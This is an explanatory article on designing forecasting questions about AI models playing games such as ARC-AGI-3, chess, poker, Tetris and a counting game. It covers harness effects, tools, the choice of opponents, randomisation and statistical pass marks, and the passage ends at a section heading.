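The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then finish several levels. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, although OpenAI notes that models are not told this. Because the model has to learn as it plays, how much it can retain from earlier turns matters a lot.

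On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games. With one harness it scored 62.7%, and with the other 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
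| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It provides all the information needed to solve each game, but the model carries forward only what it chooses to write in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the history with a shorter version (compaction).

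The difference in effort settings explains very little of the gap between the two headline scores. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than Astra with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter runs also cost less at every effort setting.

In the Standard harness column, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Chance may be part of the reason, because ARC Prize uses a single run for each result instead of averaging several. Either way, an author can't assume that each step up in effort will raise the score.

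OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published that July, had already argued that memory was holding its models back. It describes how the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to delete the oldest part.

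When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own product, and because it changed both settings together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. ARC Prize's later experiment is stronger evidence because an outside organisation ran it and still found a large gap.

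Each side has a sensible reason for preferring its own harness. ARC Prize wants to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface. OpenAI wants tests to match the settings in its own products. The Standard harness is the better choice for a question about whether OpenAI's model will beat Google's, while the adapter shows more accurately what a customer could get the model to do.

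A question that doesn't specify the prompt, interface and tools can't be resolved fairly. "Will GPT-6 Astra score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3?" resolves Yes with one harness and No with the other, and the same organisation published both results on the same day. Adding the word "official" wouldn't help, since ARC Prize now plans to report both scores.

News coverage would also have misled a careless resolver. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement. A resolver who relied on those reports would have overstated the gain between the two models by 37 points.

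### Code, game engines and other help

ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The people who provided the human baseline had no such help, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

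Tools may make an even bigger difference to weaker models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% with the company's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The company is promoting its software, and ARC Prize doesn't normally verify outside results, so this is weak evidence for the exact figure. TNW reports a similar jump for the same model with a harness built by Nvidia.

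But extra machinery does not always help. In a competition for open-source ARC-AGI-3 systems, ARC Prize (2026) found that one prize-winning entry had its best run with all its extra machinery switched off.

In some games, a code tool changes what the question tests. A model that can run code in chess might be able to download a chess program and copy its moves. In the Numbers Game, a few lines of code can work backwards from 30 and find every winning move, so the question would test whether the model writes such a program. Moving to code is a natural step for a developer. In a16z's *I Built TetrisBench, Where LLMs Compete at Playing Tetris*, the builder began by sending models the full board and asking for the next move, but the article recommends turning the problem into a coding task when models struggle.

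Another model can also act as a tool. *LLM CHESS* tested this with DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoner that often broke the format. A model that was better at following instructions wrote the final reply, using suggestions from DeepSeek-R1 and a second model. The score against an opponent making random moves rose from 32% to 63%, and every game now reached a proper end. Whether this counts as DeepSeek-R1 playing chess depends on the question's criteria.

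The simplest rule is ARC Prize's default, under which a model has no tools unless the published settings list them. A question that allows tools should name each one, because "standard tools" will mean something different by the time the next model comes out.

### One prompt, or any prompt

Everything so far has assumed a fixed-prompt question, where the author fixes the prompt and harness in advance. A best-effort question instead asks whether anybody can get the model to reach the standard with any permitted prompt or harness.

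Manifold's *Will a prompt for Tetris be found* (2024), by the user Lovre, is a best-effort question. It asks whether anyone will find a prompt that makes GPT-4V or Gemini Pro Vision, two early models that could read images, place more than 30 Tetris pieces per game on average. It resolves No if nobody finds one by the end of 2024. The stored copy does not show the outcome.

Lovre and a collaborator had already run the experiment themselves, as described in *Putting multimodal LLMs to the Tetris test*. They showed the models a screenshot and varied three parts of the prompt: whether the model chose one action at a time or a whole sequence ending with dropping the piece, whether the prompt included two worked examples, and whether it asked for step-by-step reasoning. They tried nearly all eight combinations.

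*Putting multimodal LLMs to the Tetris test* reports that the best prompts averaged 21.2 pieces for GPT-4V and 19.96 for Gemini Pro Vision, compared with about 11.5 for random moves. It counts pieces because the models almost never completed a line. GPT-4V cleared none in its 60 final games, and Gemini cleared two in 200. When a reader suggested a clearer display, Lovre replied that the team had already tried a single colour for all the pieces and a smaller board, and neither had helped much.

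This leaves open what the models could do. Two people had tried a handful of prompts in a limited time, so a question that fixed their best prompt would mostly have measured the quality of that prompt. The chess and ARC-AGI-3 results are stronger evidence of this problem, since changing the format or memory sometimes raised scores by more than 20 points. The question writer also has to write a fixed prompt before the new model exists, and will probably have tested it on older models with different weaknesses. One failure with one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model can't do something.

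With a fixed prompt, everyone is forecasting the same experiment. The tester can run it in an afternoon, other people can repeat it, and the results can be compared across models. A No is as informative as a Yes, because the model was definitely tested.

A best-effort question may resolve No only because nobody tried very hard. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a good enough prompt exists and, if it does, a 50% chance that somebody will find it and submit it in time. The correct forecast is 30%, and a reader who takes this as the chance that the model is capable will underestimate that chance by half. Lovre offered between 60 and 200 dollars for a much better prompt, which may have encouraged a few people but would hardly pay for weeks of work.

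A model can also pass a best-effort question by luck if people try enough prompts. Suppose a model plays clean games 70% of the time whatever the prompt, and the pass mark is nine clean games out of ten. A single attempt passes about 15% of the time, but if people try 20 prompts and report the best, there is about a 96% chance that at least one passes. The question's author can correct for this by retesting the best prompt in new games and counting only those games.

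The Tetris question has several gaps, which matter more because the prompt is open. It does not specify the number of games. A reader asked whether GPT-4o counted, and the stored copy shows no answer. "Various common sense restrictions" apply, including a ban on offloading any of the reasoning to other software. It isn't clear whether a program that turns the screenshot into a grid of letters would break this rule. For the related cash prize, the Manifold page sets the mark for GPT-4V at 30.2 pieces, but the code repository, *models playing tetris*, requires at least ten more than the previous best, which comes to 31.2.

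Another Manifold question, *Will anyone prompt a GPT model to play "Colossal Cave Adventure" well*, specifies much better what is allowed. It is about a 1976 text adventure and defines playing well as bringing back at least five treasures. The prompt may begin with any introduction, but each later turn must follow a fixed pattern in which only the game's text changes. The harness may remind the model what it is carrying or which room it is in, because a human player could get this information by typing a command. It may not give hints that depend on the situation, and the model may not use outside software or special training.

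This gives authors a practical test for most games. The harness may pass on information that a human player could get from the game itself, but the model should have to work out anything that somebody had to work out. A text version of the Tetris board would be allowed, but a list of the best places to put the next piece would not.

An author who can't choose between the two types can post both with the same pass mark. The difference between the two probabilities would show how much forecasters expect from better prompts and harnesses. The titles should make the distinction obvious, with "using the prompt below" in one and "will anyone get" in the other.

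For a fixed-prompt version of the Tetris question, the criteria could read:

> The resolver will play 25 games with the model snapshot and reasoning effort named below, using the attached prompt and harness code unchanged. Before each piece, the harness will send the model a screenshot and the moves made so far. If a reply contains no valid move or takes longer than ten minutes, the harness will prompt the model once more, and if that also fails, it will drop the piece straight down. The model may not use code, web search or any other tool. The question resolves Yes if the model places more than 30 pieces per game on average, and No otherwise.

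The best-effort version spends fewer words on the prompt and more on the limits:

> Anyone may enter by posting a prompt, working harness code and the records of at least ten games before the closing date. Only the model snapshot named below counts. The harness may turn the screen into text, repeat earlier moves and save the model's own notes. It may not suggest, rank or remove legal moves, and it may not use another model or a Tetris program. Nobody may train the model for this task. After the closing date, the resolver will take the entry with the highest average in its posted records and play 25 new games with it. The question resolves Yes if the model places an average of more than 30 pieces per game in the new games, and No if it doesn't or if nobody enters.

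## Choosing and randomising the opponent

Even with a fixed prompt and harness, a model's results depend on who it plays. The question writer can choose a random mover, which picks each legal move with equal probability; a perfect player, which never gives up a forced win; or a graded opponent, which is a game program that can play at several known strengths. The opponent can also be another language model or a person.

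| Opponent | Cost | Repeatability | What a win means | Room for stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | Almost nothing | Very good, with saved random numbers | The model can finish a game and play with some purpose | Very little |
| Perfect player | Low, if the game is small enough to solve | Very good | The model had a winning position and kept it | None beyond perfect play |
| Graded opponent | Low | Good, with a fixed version and settings | The model may be stronger than a known level | Plenty, up to the top level |
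| Other models | High, because both players cost money | Poor once a company withdraws a model | The model may be stronger than that rival | Grows as new models join |
| Humans | Hours of somebody's time | Poor | The model beat that person on that day | Up to the best player available |

Testing a model against another model costs more than testing it against an ordinary chess program. According to *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a website that rates models at chess, an average game costs $3.95 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least $1.58 for GPT-6 Astra, both at high reasoning effort. At those prices, a hundred games between the two would cost over $550, while a hundred games between Astra and a chess program would cost at least $158.

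### Two opponents for the Numbers Game

The opponent in the Numbers Game question on Manifold moves at random. If the model makes a mistake and leaves a total T between 20 and 29, the opponent needs at least 30 − T to win. T − 19 of the ten numbers are large enough, so it wins at once with probability (T − 19)/10, which rises from 1/10 at T = 20 to 1 at T = 29.

The other nine times, the model gets another turn with a total from 21 to 29 and can finish the game. A model that left a total of 20 in each of 100 games and finished whenever it got the chance would win about 90 of them, but its score for clean games (those without an unforced mistake) would be zero.

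A perfect opponent makes the test useless. If it moves first, it opens with 8. The model can only bring the total to between 9 and 18, and the perfect player then makes 19. On every turn, all the totals the model can reach let its opponent win, so none of its moves counts as an unforced mistake. Any player that makes legal moves scores 100% for clean games, including one that always adds 1. If the author counted wins instead, every model would score 0%.

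Letting the model move first hardly helps. If it opens with anything except 8, the winning move, the perfect player reaches 8 or 19 and the model again has no chance to make a mistake. Only models that open with 8 can make an unforced mistake later in the game.

The author therefore has to choose the opponent and the measure together. A random mover works badly if the author counts wins, but fairly well if the author counts mistakes, because it brings the model to many different totals at which a mistake is possible. A perfect player is useful only if the model moves first and the author counts wins, and that is a much harder question than whether GPT-5 is "at least a tiny bit strategic".

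A better opponent for this question is a random mover that takes an immediate win. It picks at random until it faces a total of 20 or more, then adds enough to reach 30. The win rates below are for three imaginary players, assuming the two sides take turns going first.

| Player | Wins against a random mover | Wins against one that takes an immediate win |
|---|---|---|
| Picks every number at random | 50% | 20% |
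| Looks one move ahead | 94% | 88% |
| Plays perfectly | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The middle row is for the one-move player described earlier. The gap between it and the random player is 68 percentage points against the new opponent, instead of 44.

The change has little effect on the number of clean games, because the two opponents behave identically until the model leaves 20 or more. Its main advantage is that every unforced mistake now loses the game at once, so every win is a clean game and the resolver only has to check the losses. Those checks are still necessary because losses can also be clean. For example, the player that looks one move ahead never makes an unforced mistake, but it loses about 12% of its games because its opponent happens to leave it on 19.

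### What a random mover shows about chess

*LLM CHESS* also started with a random mover as the opponent. More than 50 models each played 30 games against it as Black. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could finish a game at all before paying for games against a stronger opponent.

Many models could not. Across the 44 models that scored above zero, the games ended as follows:

| How the game ended | Models trained to reason | Other models |
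|---|---|---|
| The model broke the rules of the interface or ran out of attempts | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| The random mover gave checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| The model gave checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |

Nearly all of the models' losses to the random mover came from invalid replies rather than from being outplayed, so a forecaster who read only that a model "lost to random play" would misunderstand what happened.

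GPT-4o drew 90% of its games, and its games lasted an average of 195 half-moves out of the 200 allowed. It could keep making legal moves, but it rarely checkmated an opponent with no plan.

Because a draw counts as half a win, the overall score can hide these differences. Qwen2.5-Max scored 48% by drawing almost all its games and winning none. DeepSeek-R1 won 23% of its games but lost 60% through invalid replies, so it scored 32%. With a pass mark of 40%, Qwen2.5-Max would have passed and DeepSeek-R1 would have failed. If the question's author cares about winning, the criteria should count checkmates.

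A random mover also stops being useful once models are good enough. With medium reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games, so no later model could do better on that test. A perfect record puts no upper limit on estimates of a model's strength, and the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, a continuing version of the same project, leaves the rating blank for a model that has won every game or lost every game.

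### Graded opponents

For the stronger models, *LLM CHESS* switched to Dragon, a chess engine with 25 skill levels. The researchers estimate that level 1 has an Elo rating of about 250 on the scale used by Chess.com, and that each level above it adds 125 points. (Elo ratings can be used to predict the score between two players.) They used levels 1 to 10, with 30 games at each level a model played.

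The strongest model in this phase was o3 at low effort. Its rating of about 758 is close to level 5 and slightly above the average Chess.com player. It had already won 27 games and drawn three against the random mover, but a forecaster could have learned very little from those results about how far it was from a good human player.

These results are from 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* includes models released as late as November 2026. It rates GPT-6 Astra (high effort) at 1996 from 61 games and Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) at 2243 from 13 games, compared with 1334 for the older o3.

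The 758 and 1334 ratings for o3 come from projects that use different rating scales and may also use different harnesses and settings, so the gap of almost 600 points does not measure improvement. Ratings within the newer table are more comparable because they all depend on the same four fixed opponents: a random bot at 400, two Maia programs at 1628 and 1816, and the chess engine eubos at 2357. Still, the table is one website's work, and it ranks Carbon first on only 13 games.

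A single opponent can quickly become too easy, as the weaker Maia shows. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 13 language models could beat it, but more than a dozen models in the newer table have a higher rating than it does. A question about beating this Maia would have been too hard for those 13 models, but would probably be too easy for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025 and has a rating of 1963 at high reasoning effort.

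A resolver should also be careful with the name Maia-1100, because Liu and colleagues put the program's actual Lichess rating at about 1600. A question that asked whether a model could "beat an 1100-rated program" might therefore have two answers, depending on whether the resolver used the name or the rating.

A random mover can be an informative opponent even when stronger ones are available. The random bot in the newer table has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games. Many of the models ranked below it often try illegal moves, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's first attempt was legal only 48% of the time.

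*BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has a ladder of graded opponents for each of eight games, including chess, poker and mahjong. The opponents are programs from Botzone, a website where people enter game-playing bots in competitions. Level 0 plays random moves, and each higher level usually beats the one below it in 70 to 90% of games. These gaps are large enough to notice but small enough for a model to move up a level.

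Where they could, the researchers used up to four bots per level and chose ones that worked in different ways. Otherwise, a model might find one program's weakness and beat it every time without being very good at the game.

A model moves up when it wins at least half of its games against the bots at its current level. Otherwise, its progress towards the next level is twice its win rate. A model that wins 34% of its games at level 1 is therefore 68% of the way to level 2.

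The win rate leaves out draws, so one win, one loss and thirty draws in a 32-game match would be enough to advance. A question writer using this system would need to decide whether that result should count as a Yes.

All five leading models that Li and colleagues tested got past the random mover in every game. Gemini 3 Pro did best overall and reached level 5 in both Gomoku (five in a row) and the board game Ataxx. It also reached 50% against the strongest poker bots, so the poker ladder had no stronger bots left to measure a better model.

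The chess ladder had the opposite problem. Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B all reached level 1 and made no further progress, and GPT-5.2 made none after reaching level 2. The researchers acknowledge that the gaps between their chess programs are too large. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had models play chess against one another, Gemini 3 Pro finished more than 1,300 rating points above DeepSeek V3.2, although the two have identical results on the Botzone ladder.

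An author who uses a graded opponent should therefore test it against a few existing models first. If, at the chosen level, they all win easily or all lose every game, the question may also be too easy or too hard for the next model.

### Pools of language models

Li and colleagues object to tests in which language models play only each other, for three reasons. The results are relative, so coming first means only that a model did better than the others in the pool. The pool changes as companies release and withdraw models, which makes results from different years hard to compare. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and twenty make 190.

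The cost objection is the weakest of these for a forecasting question about one coming model, because the existing models don't need to play each other again. At 40 games per opponent, the new model would play 800 games against a pool of twenty models, compared with 200 against five fixed programs. The question's author could also choose only five models from the pool, which would bring the total down to 200.

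Game Arena sets the lowest-rated chess player's rating to zero and measures all other ratings from there. Gemini 3 Pro's rating of 1325 is therefore how far it is above DeepSeek V3.2, the lowest-rated player. If a different model came last in the next tournament, a question about whether the top rating will reach 1400 could resolve differently even if the leader played equally well.

One weak player can also distort everybody else's results. In Game Arena's poker tournament, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured winnings in big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) per 100 hands. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9, which added an average of about 10.5 to the overall result of each of its nine opponents. Gemini 3 Flash finished with a profit of only 5.5, less than that average gain.

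Grok 4 finished third with a profit of 27.1, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It beat GPT-5 mini in 90% of their matches. Grok 4 would therefore have looked stronger on a question about average winnings, which would include the large amounts it took from weak players, than on one about how many opponents it could beat.

The BotzoneBench and Game Arena results also disagree about some of the same models. Both projects tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at two-player Texas Hold'em:

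| Model | Against Botzone's poker bots | Against other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | First of five leading models | Eighth of ten |
| GPT-5.2 | Stuck at level 1, just short of level 2 | First of ten |

The opponents may explain part of this reversal, but the projects also used different prompts and measures. A BotzoneBench match lasts 20 hands, and whoever has more chips at the end wins, while Game Arena counts how many chips a model wins over thousands of hands. Gemini 3 Pro played cautiously in both, which might help protect a small lead in a short match but make a large profit less likely. Whatever the cause, "Will the next Gemini be better than GPT-5.2 at poker?" is too vague to forecast.

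The opponents in a pool get stronger as models improve, so the test is less likely to become too easy than one against a fixed program. Pools also suit questions about whether one company's model will beat another's. For a question about progress over several years, a graded program is better because the question's author can keep a copy of it. Game Arena uses a pool, but its researchers also played models against several levels of the chess engine Stockfish to get a rough idea of their strength outside the pool.

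### Seats, openings and cards

After choosing an opponent, the question writer must also account for luck and any advantage from moving first. In Game Arena's chess tournament, each pair of models plays 40 games, and each model plays White in 20. *LLM CHESS* normally has the model play Black in every game. This makes its results comparable with each other, but the two models that also played White scored higher as White.

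Games can also be too similar. When the models in Game Arena chose their own openings, they all favoured the Sicilian Defence, a popular reply to White's most common first move. If many games follow the same opening, a model's results can depend on how well it knows that opening, and 40 games provide less information than 40 games with varied openings would.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore ran a second tournament in which each game began from one of 20 popular openings, each consisting of one move by White and one by Black. The ranking barely changed. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash swapped first and second place, but they were very close in both tournaments. The researchers needed this second tournament to find out that the models' tendency to play the Sicilian had little effect on the original ranking.

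Card games need a different method, because a player with better cards can win while playing worse. The poker tournament used a technique from bridge and computer poker. The researchers shuffled the decks in advance and had each pair play every sequence of 100 hands twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. If one model got a pair of aces against a weak hand, its opponent later got the same aces against the same weak hand. Each pair played 10,000 deals twice, for a total of 20,000 hands.

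This removes much of the luck but not all of it. A hand that starts with the same cards can still develop differently, because the two models can bet differently the second time and their play can depend on earlier hands in the current sequence.

Li and colleagues use the same 32 random seeds for every match, so each model faces the same deals. This makes comparisons fairer, but those deals might suit one style of play. An author with enough time could compare models on one set of seeds and check the result on a second set.

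In the Numbers Game, the author can prepare the random opponent's numbers in advance. Even if both players always add 1, a game lasts only 30 turns, so the opponent needs at most 15 numbers. The author could generate 20 lists of 15 numbers and use one list per game, with the model moving first in ten games and second in the other ten. When the opponent can win immediately, the author would ignore the list and play the smallest number that reaches 30. Anyone could then check the opponent's moves, and another tester could test an older model with the same lists.

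Randomising within a game does nothing to make the result apply to other games. In Game Arena's chess and poker tournaments, the order of the models was very different:

| Model | Chess | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1st | 8th |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2nd | 6th |
| o3 | 3rd | 2nd |
| GPT-5.2 | 4th | 1st |
| Grok 4 | 5th | 3rd |

These tournaments are large and their conditions are carefully balanced, so bad luck is unlikely to explain Gemini 3 Pro's fall from first to eighth. A question that uses one game should name that game in its title instead of asking about "strategic ability".

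### Human opponents

A question about beating a person is easy to understand and often more interesting than one about beating level 6 of a program. For example, the user mr_mino created *Which of these Language Models will beat me at chess?* on Manifold. mr_mino has a rating of about 1900 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and plays one rapid game against each new model, always as White. A model's option resolves Yes if the model wins, No if it loses and 50% if the game is a draw.

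If a model seems hopelessly behind, by about a rook with no compensation, the author sends the position to a friend, and the game ends if the friend agrees. This happened against Claude Opus 4.7 after the model blundered a bishop. Using a chess program with a stated cut-off would be easier for others to check, but asking a second person is still much better than letting the author decide alone.

A single game is a very small test. If a model has a 30% chance of beating the author, its option will probably resolve No. The page also has options such as "Any model announced before 2030", which resolve Yes if any one of the models wins. If the author plays ten models and each has a 10% chance, there is about a 65% chance that at least one wins, although none of them is close to as good as the author. A high probability on one of these options therefore doesn't mean that forecasters expect models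 to become better than a 1900-rated player.

Human opponents also change over time. In six games posted on the page, against models from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, the first two moves on each side are the same, and the author develops a bishop the same way and wins. The author now has a lot of practice playing language models in this opening, so the tenth model may face a harder opponent than the first did. The author may also get better or worse at chess before the last options resolve in the 2030s.

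The question is still reasonable, because its criteria are clear that it is about whether models will beat one particular person. But its resolution would be much weaker evidence for a claim about "human-level chess".

Some testers use several people. In Lunt's small tournament, five people competed as one entrant, and each person could play each board game only once. The team scored 5 out of 5 at both chess and Go, while GPT-5 scored 4 out of 5 at each. The players were Lunt's friends and family, so another group could easily have done better or worse. An author who repeats such a test should record each player's rating or experience.

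People can also help to set the scale when a game has no opponent. Epoch AI tested models on the card game Earthborne Rangers and counted how much fatigue, a kind of damage, they took per round. An expert human took about 0.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, and random play took 3.5. By fatigue per round, the models are about 48% of the way from random play to the expert. But fatigue also limits how many rounds a player gets in a day. Random play got about 5.3 rounds, the models 7.7 and the expert 15, which puts the models only 25% of the way. A question about getting "halfway to an expert" therefore needs to specify which measure to use.

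### Whether weak opponents draw weak play

Language models learn to predict text, so a weak opponent might affect them differently from an ordinary chess program. A record full of silly moves looks like a game between beginners, and a likely next move is another beginner's move. If models respond this way, they will look worse against a random mover than against a serious opponent.

It's not clear that they do. The training data may contain very few games with random moves, and in those games the other player would usually win easily. Companies also train chat models to follow instructions, so a prompt that asks for a strong move may affect their play more than the earlier moves do.

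The idea that a model plays worse against a weaker opponent seems most plausible for a model that simply continues a game record. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* gives one such model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a rating of 1643, slightly above Maia-1100, and gives the ordinary GPT-3.5 Turbo −500. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct can therefore play reasonable chess, but its overall rating doesn't show whether it plays worse when its opponent does.

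The best available evidence comes from the *LLM CHESS* experiment that added the earlier moves to the prompt. With the standard interface, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini both scored higher when they could see the earlier moves, even though these included all the random mover's moves. When the only available action was to make a move, both scored slightly lower with the earlier moves, but with 30 games this could easily be chance.

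Both models' scores rose with the standard interface, but they should have fallen if a record of bad moves made these models play much worse. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because both were reasoning models at low effort and the earlier moves may have helped them in other ways that hid any harm. A model can also tell from the position alone that its opponent is weak.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that how many times a model had to retry after an invalid chess move varied a lot with its opponent's strength. This doesn't settle the question either, because different opponents lead to different positions. For example, models often failed to get out of check, and some opponents give check more often than others. Random moves also produce positions that a model has rarely seen, and Pleiss and colleagues found more illegal moves in such positions even though their models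 had no opponent.

In some games, playing differently against a weak opponent is good strategy. In poker, Game Arena prompts models to exploit their opponents' habits. A model whose opponent folds too often should bluff more, although some of those bluffs would be mistakes by the standard of theoretically balanced play.

A direct test would use chess positions that can be reached through either sensible or silly moves. The tester would give a model the same position with each history and compare the quality of its next move. Any consistent difference would have to come from the history.

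Until somebody runs that test on current models, an author can do a smaller check before posting a question. For the Numbers Game, they could play an older model against both the random mover that takes an immediate win and the player that looks one move ahead. The two opponents will leave the model on somewhat different totals, so the author should compare how often the model makes a mistake at each total, rather than its overall scores.

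## Setting the number of games and the pass mark

The Numbers Game question on Manifold resolves Yes if, out of 20 games, GPT-5 "does not make unforced mistakes" of the kind described "in 90% or more of them".

The 90% is ambiguous. If it means the share of clean games, GPT-5 needs at least 18 clean games to pass. If it means the share of games with mistakes, three clean games are enough, because GPT-5 fails only by making mistakes in 18 or more. The commenter who noticed this asked whether the model had to succeed in at least 90% of games or in more than 10%.

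The lower mark has some support, since the title is only about whether GPT-5 will be "at least a tiny bit strategic". The author also reports that older models made mistakes essentially every time, so three clean games would be progress. But people who write "90% or more" usually have a demanding standard in mind. A good way to choose between the readings is to work out how well a player with no strategy would do.

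### What a random mover would score

The chance baseline for this question is the share of clean games that a random mover would play against the author's random numbers. It can be calculated exactly by working backwards from near the end of the game.

Let M(t) be the probability that the tested player makes no mistake in the rest of the game when it is about to move at total t, and let O(t) be the same probability when the opponent is about to move. For t from 20 to 29, the tested player has to win at once. A random mover does so with probability (t − 19)/10, as calculated earlier for the opponent, so M(t) = (t − 19)/10.

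An opponent who moves at 19 leaves one of those ten totals, each equally likely, so O(19) is the average of their values, 0.55. At 18, the only safe number is 1, which a random mover picks a tenth of the time, so M(18) = 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055. The value at each lower total is likewise the average over the ten possible numbers, with any unforced mistake counted as zero.

The results at a total of 0 are below, with two simple players for comparison.

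| Tested player | Clean games, moving first | Clean games, moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 27% | 29% |
| Random mover, if missed wins don't count as mistakes | 57% | 62% |
| Always adds 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Looks one move ahead | 100% | 100% |

If the pass mark is three clean games in 20, a player that moves at random would pass about 94% of the time when moving first and 96% when moving second. If the mark is 18, it would pass less than once in ten million tests. A mark of three can't distinguish a player with a little strategy from one with none, so the question is worth asking only if it is read as requiring 18.

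The table also shows that the chance baseline would roughly double if the tester ignored missed wins. A model can do much worse than chance, since a player that always adds 1 almost never finishes when it should. The older models that the author tried may have made a similar systematic error.

### How often a good player fails

A mark of 18 rules out random movers, but luck still affects everybody else. Suppose a model plays each game cleanly with probability p, and the games are independent. The chance of at least k clean games out of n is

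P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, summed from x = k to n,

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x games are the clean ones. For 18 out of 20, the sum has only three terms: 190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰. At p = 0.9, these are 0.285, 0.270 and 0.122, which add up to 0.677.

| Model's true rate of clean games | Chance of at least 18 in 20 | Chance of at least 180 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
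| 70% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 80% | 21% | Under 0.1% |
| 85% | 40% | 3% |
| 90% | 68% | 56% |
| 95% | 92% | 99.9% |

With 20 games, a model that makes a mistake in one game in five on average passes about a fifth of the time. Raising the mark to 20 out of 20 would cut its chance of passing to 1%, but a model that averages 95% of games without a mistake would then pass only 36% of the time. Playing more games is the only way to reduce both the chance of passing the weaker model and the chance of failing the stronger one.

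Playing more games doesn't make the result easier to predict for a model whose true rate is exactly 90%. Its chance of passing falls from 68% with 20 games to 56% with 200, and gets closer to 50% as the number of games grows. But more games do narrow the range of models whose result is in doubt. With 20 games, any model with a true rate between about 76% and 94% has between a 10% and a 90% chance of passing. With 200 games, that range shrinks to between about 87% and 92%.

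Forecasters can use the same table. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that GPT-5's true rate is 95%, a 30% chance that it is 80%, and a 20% chance that it plays no better than a random mover. Their forecast for at least 18 out of 20 should be 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0, which is about 52%. A forecaster who knew the rate was 95% should still forecast only 92%.

Most question authors can afford to run 200 games of counting to 30, but 200 games of chess can cost hundreds of dollars. For chess, the author may have to run fewer games, accept a wider margin of error, and set the pass mark far from the score they expect the model to get.

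### What the score says about the model

After the test, people will want to know what the score says about the model's true rate. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of rates that fit the result, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. For proportions, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If p̂ is the observed share and z = 1.96, its two ends are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

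For 18 clean games out of 20, this gives a range of about 70% to 97%. For 180 out of 200, it gives 85% to 93%. For 20 out of 20, it gives 84% to 100%, whereas the simpler formula in many textbooks would give 100% at both ends, wrongly leaving no room for uncertainty after only 20 games.

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses Wilson intervals for the win rates of nine language models on six arcade-style games. Each model played five levels of each game five times, which makes 25 attempts per game. None of the nine won Boulderdash, a game of falling rocks and fast enemies. Zero wins in 25 gives an interval of 0 to 13%, so a model that wins one attempt in ten could have produced this result. Gemini 3 Flash won 24 of its 25 attempts at Escape, which gives an interval of 80% to 99%.

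These intervals assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which isn't quite true when the levels differ. Llama 3.1 405B won 8% of its attempts at Aliens, but both wins came on the same level. Its interval of 2% to 25% is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a new level. A question that uses several levels should include as many as possible, with only a few attempts at each.

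The same experiment shows how little five games can prove. When the researchers compared models on single levels, none of the 697 comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. If two equally good models play five games each and win five of the ten, one of them will have all five wins about 0.8% of the time. That is rare in one comparison but could happen several times in 697. A forecasting question that names its two models in advance involves only one comparison and doesn't need the correction.

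Games with a lot of luck need far more play. In Game Arena's poker tournament, each model played about 180,000 hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report that the interval for Gemini 3 Flash's winnings still ran from 0 to 12 big blinds per 100 hands, so it was barely clear that the model was winning.

### Elo ratings and their margins

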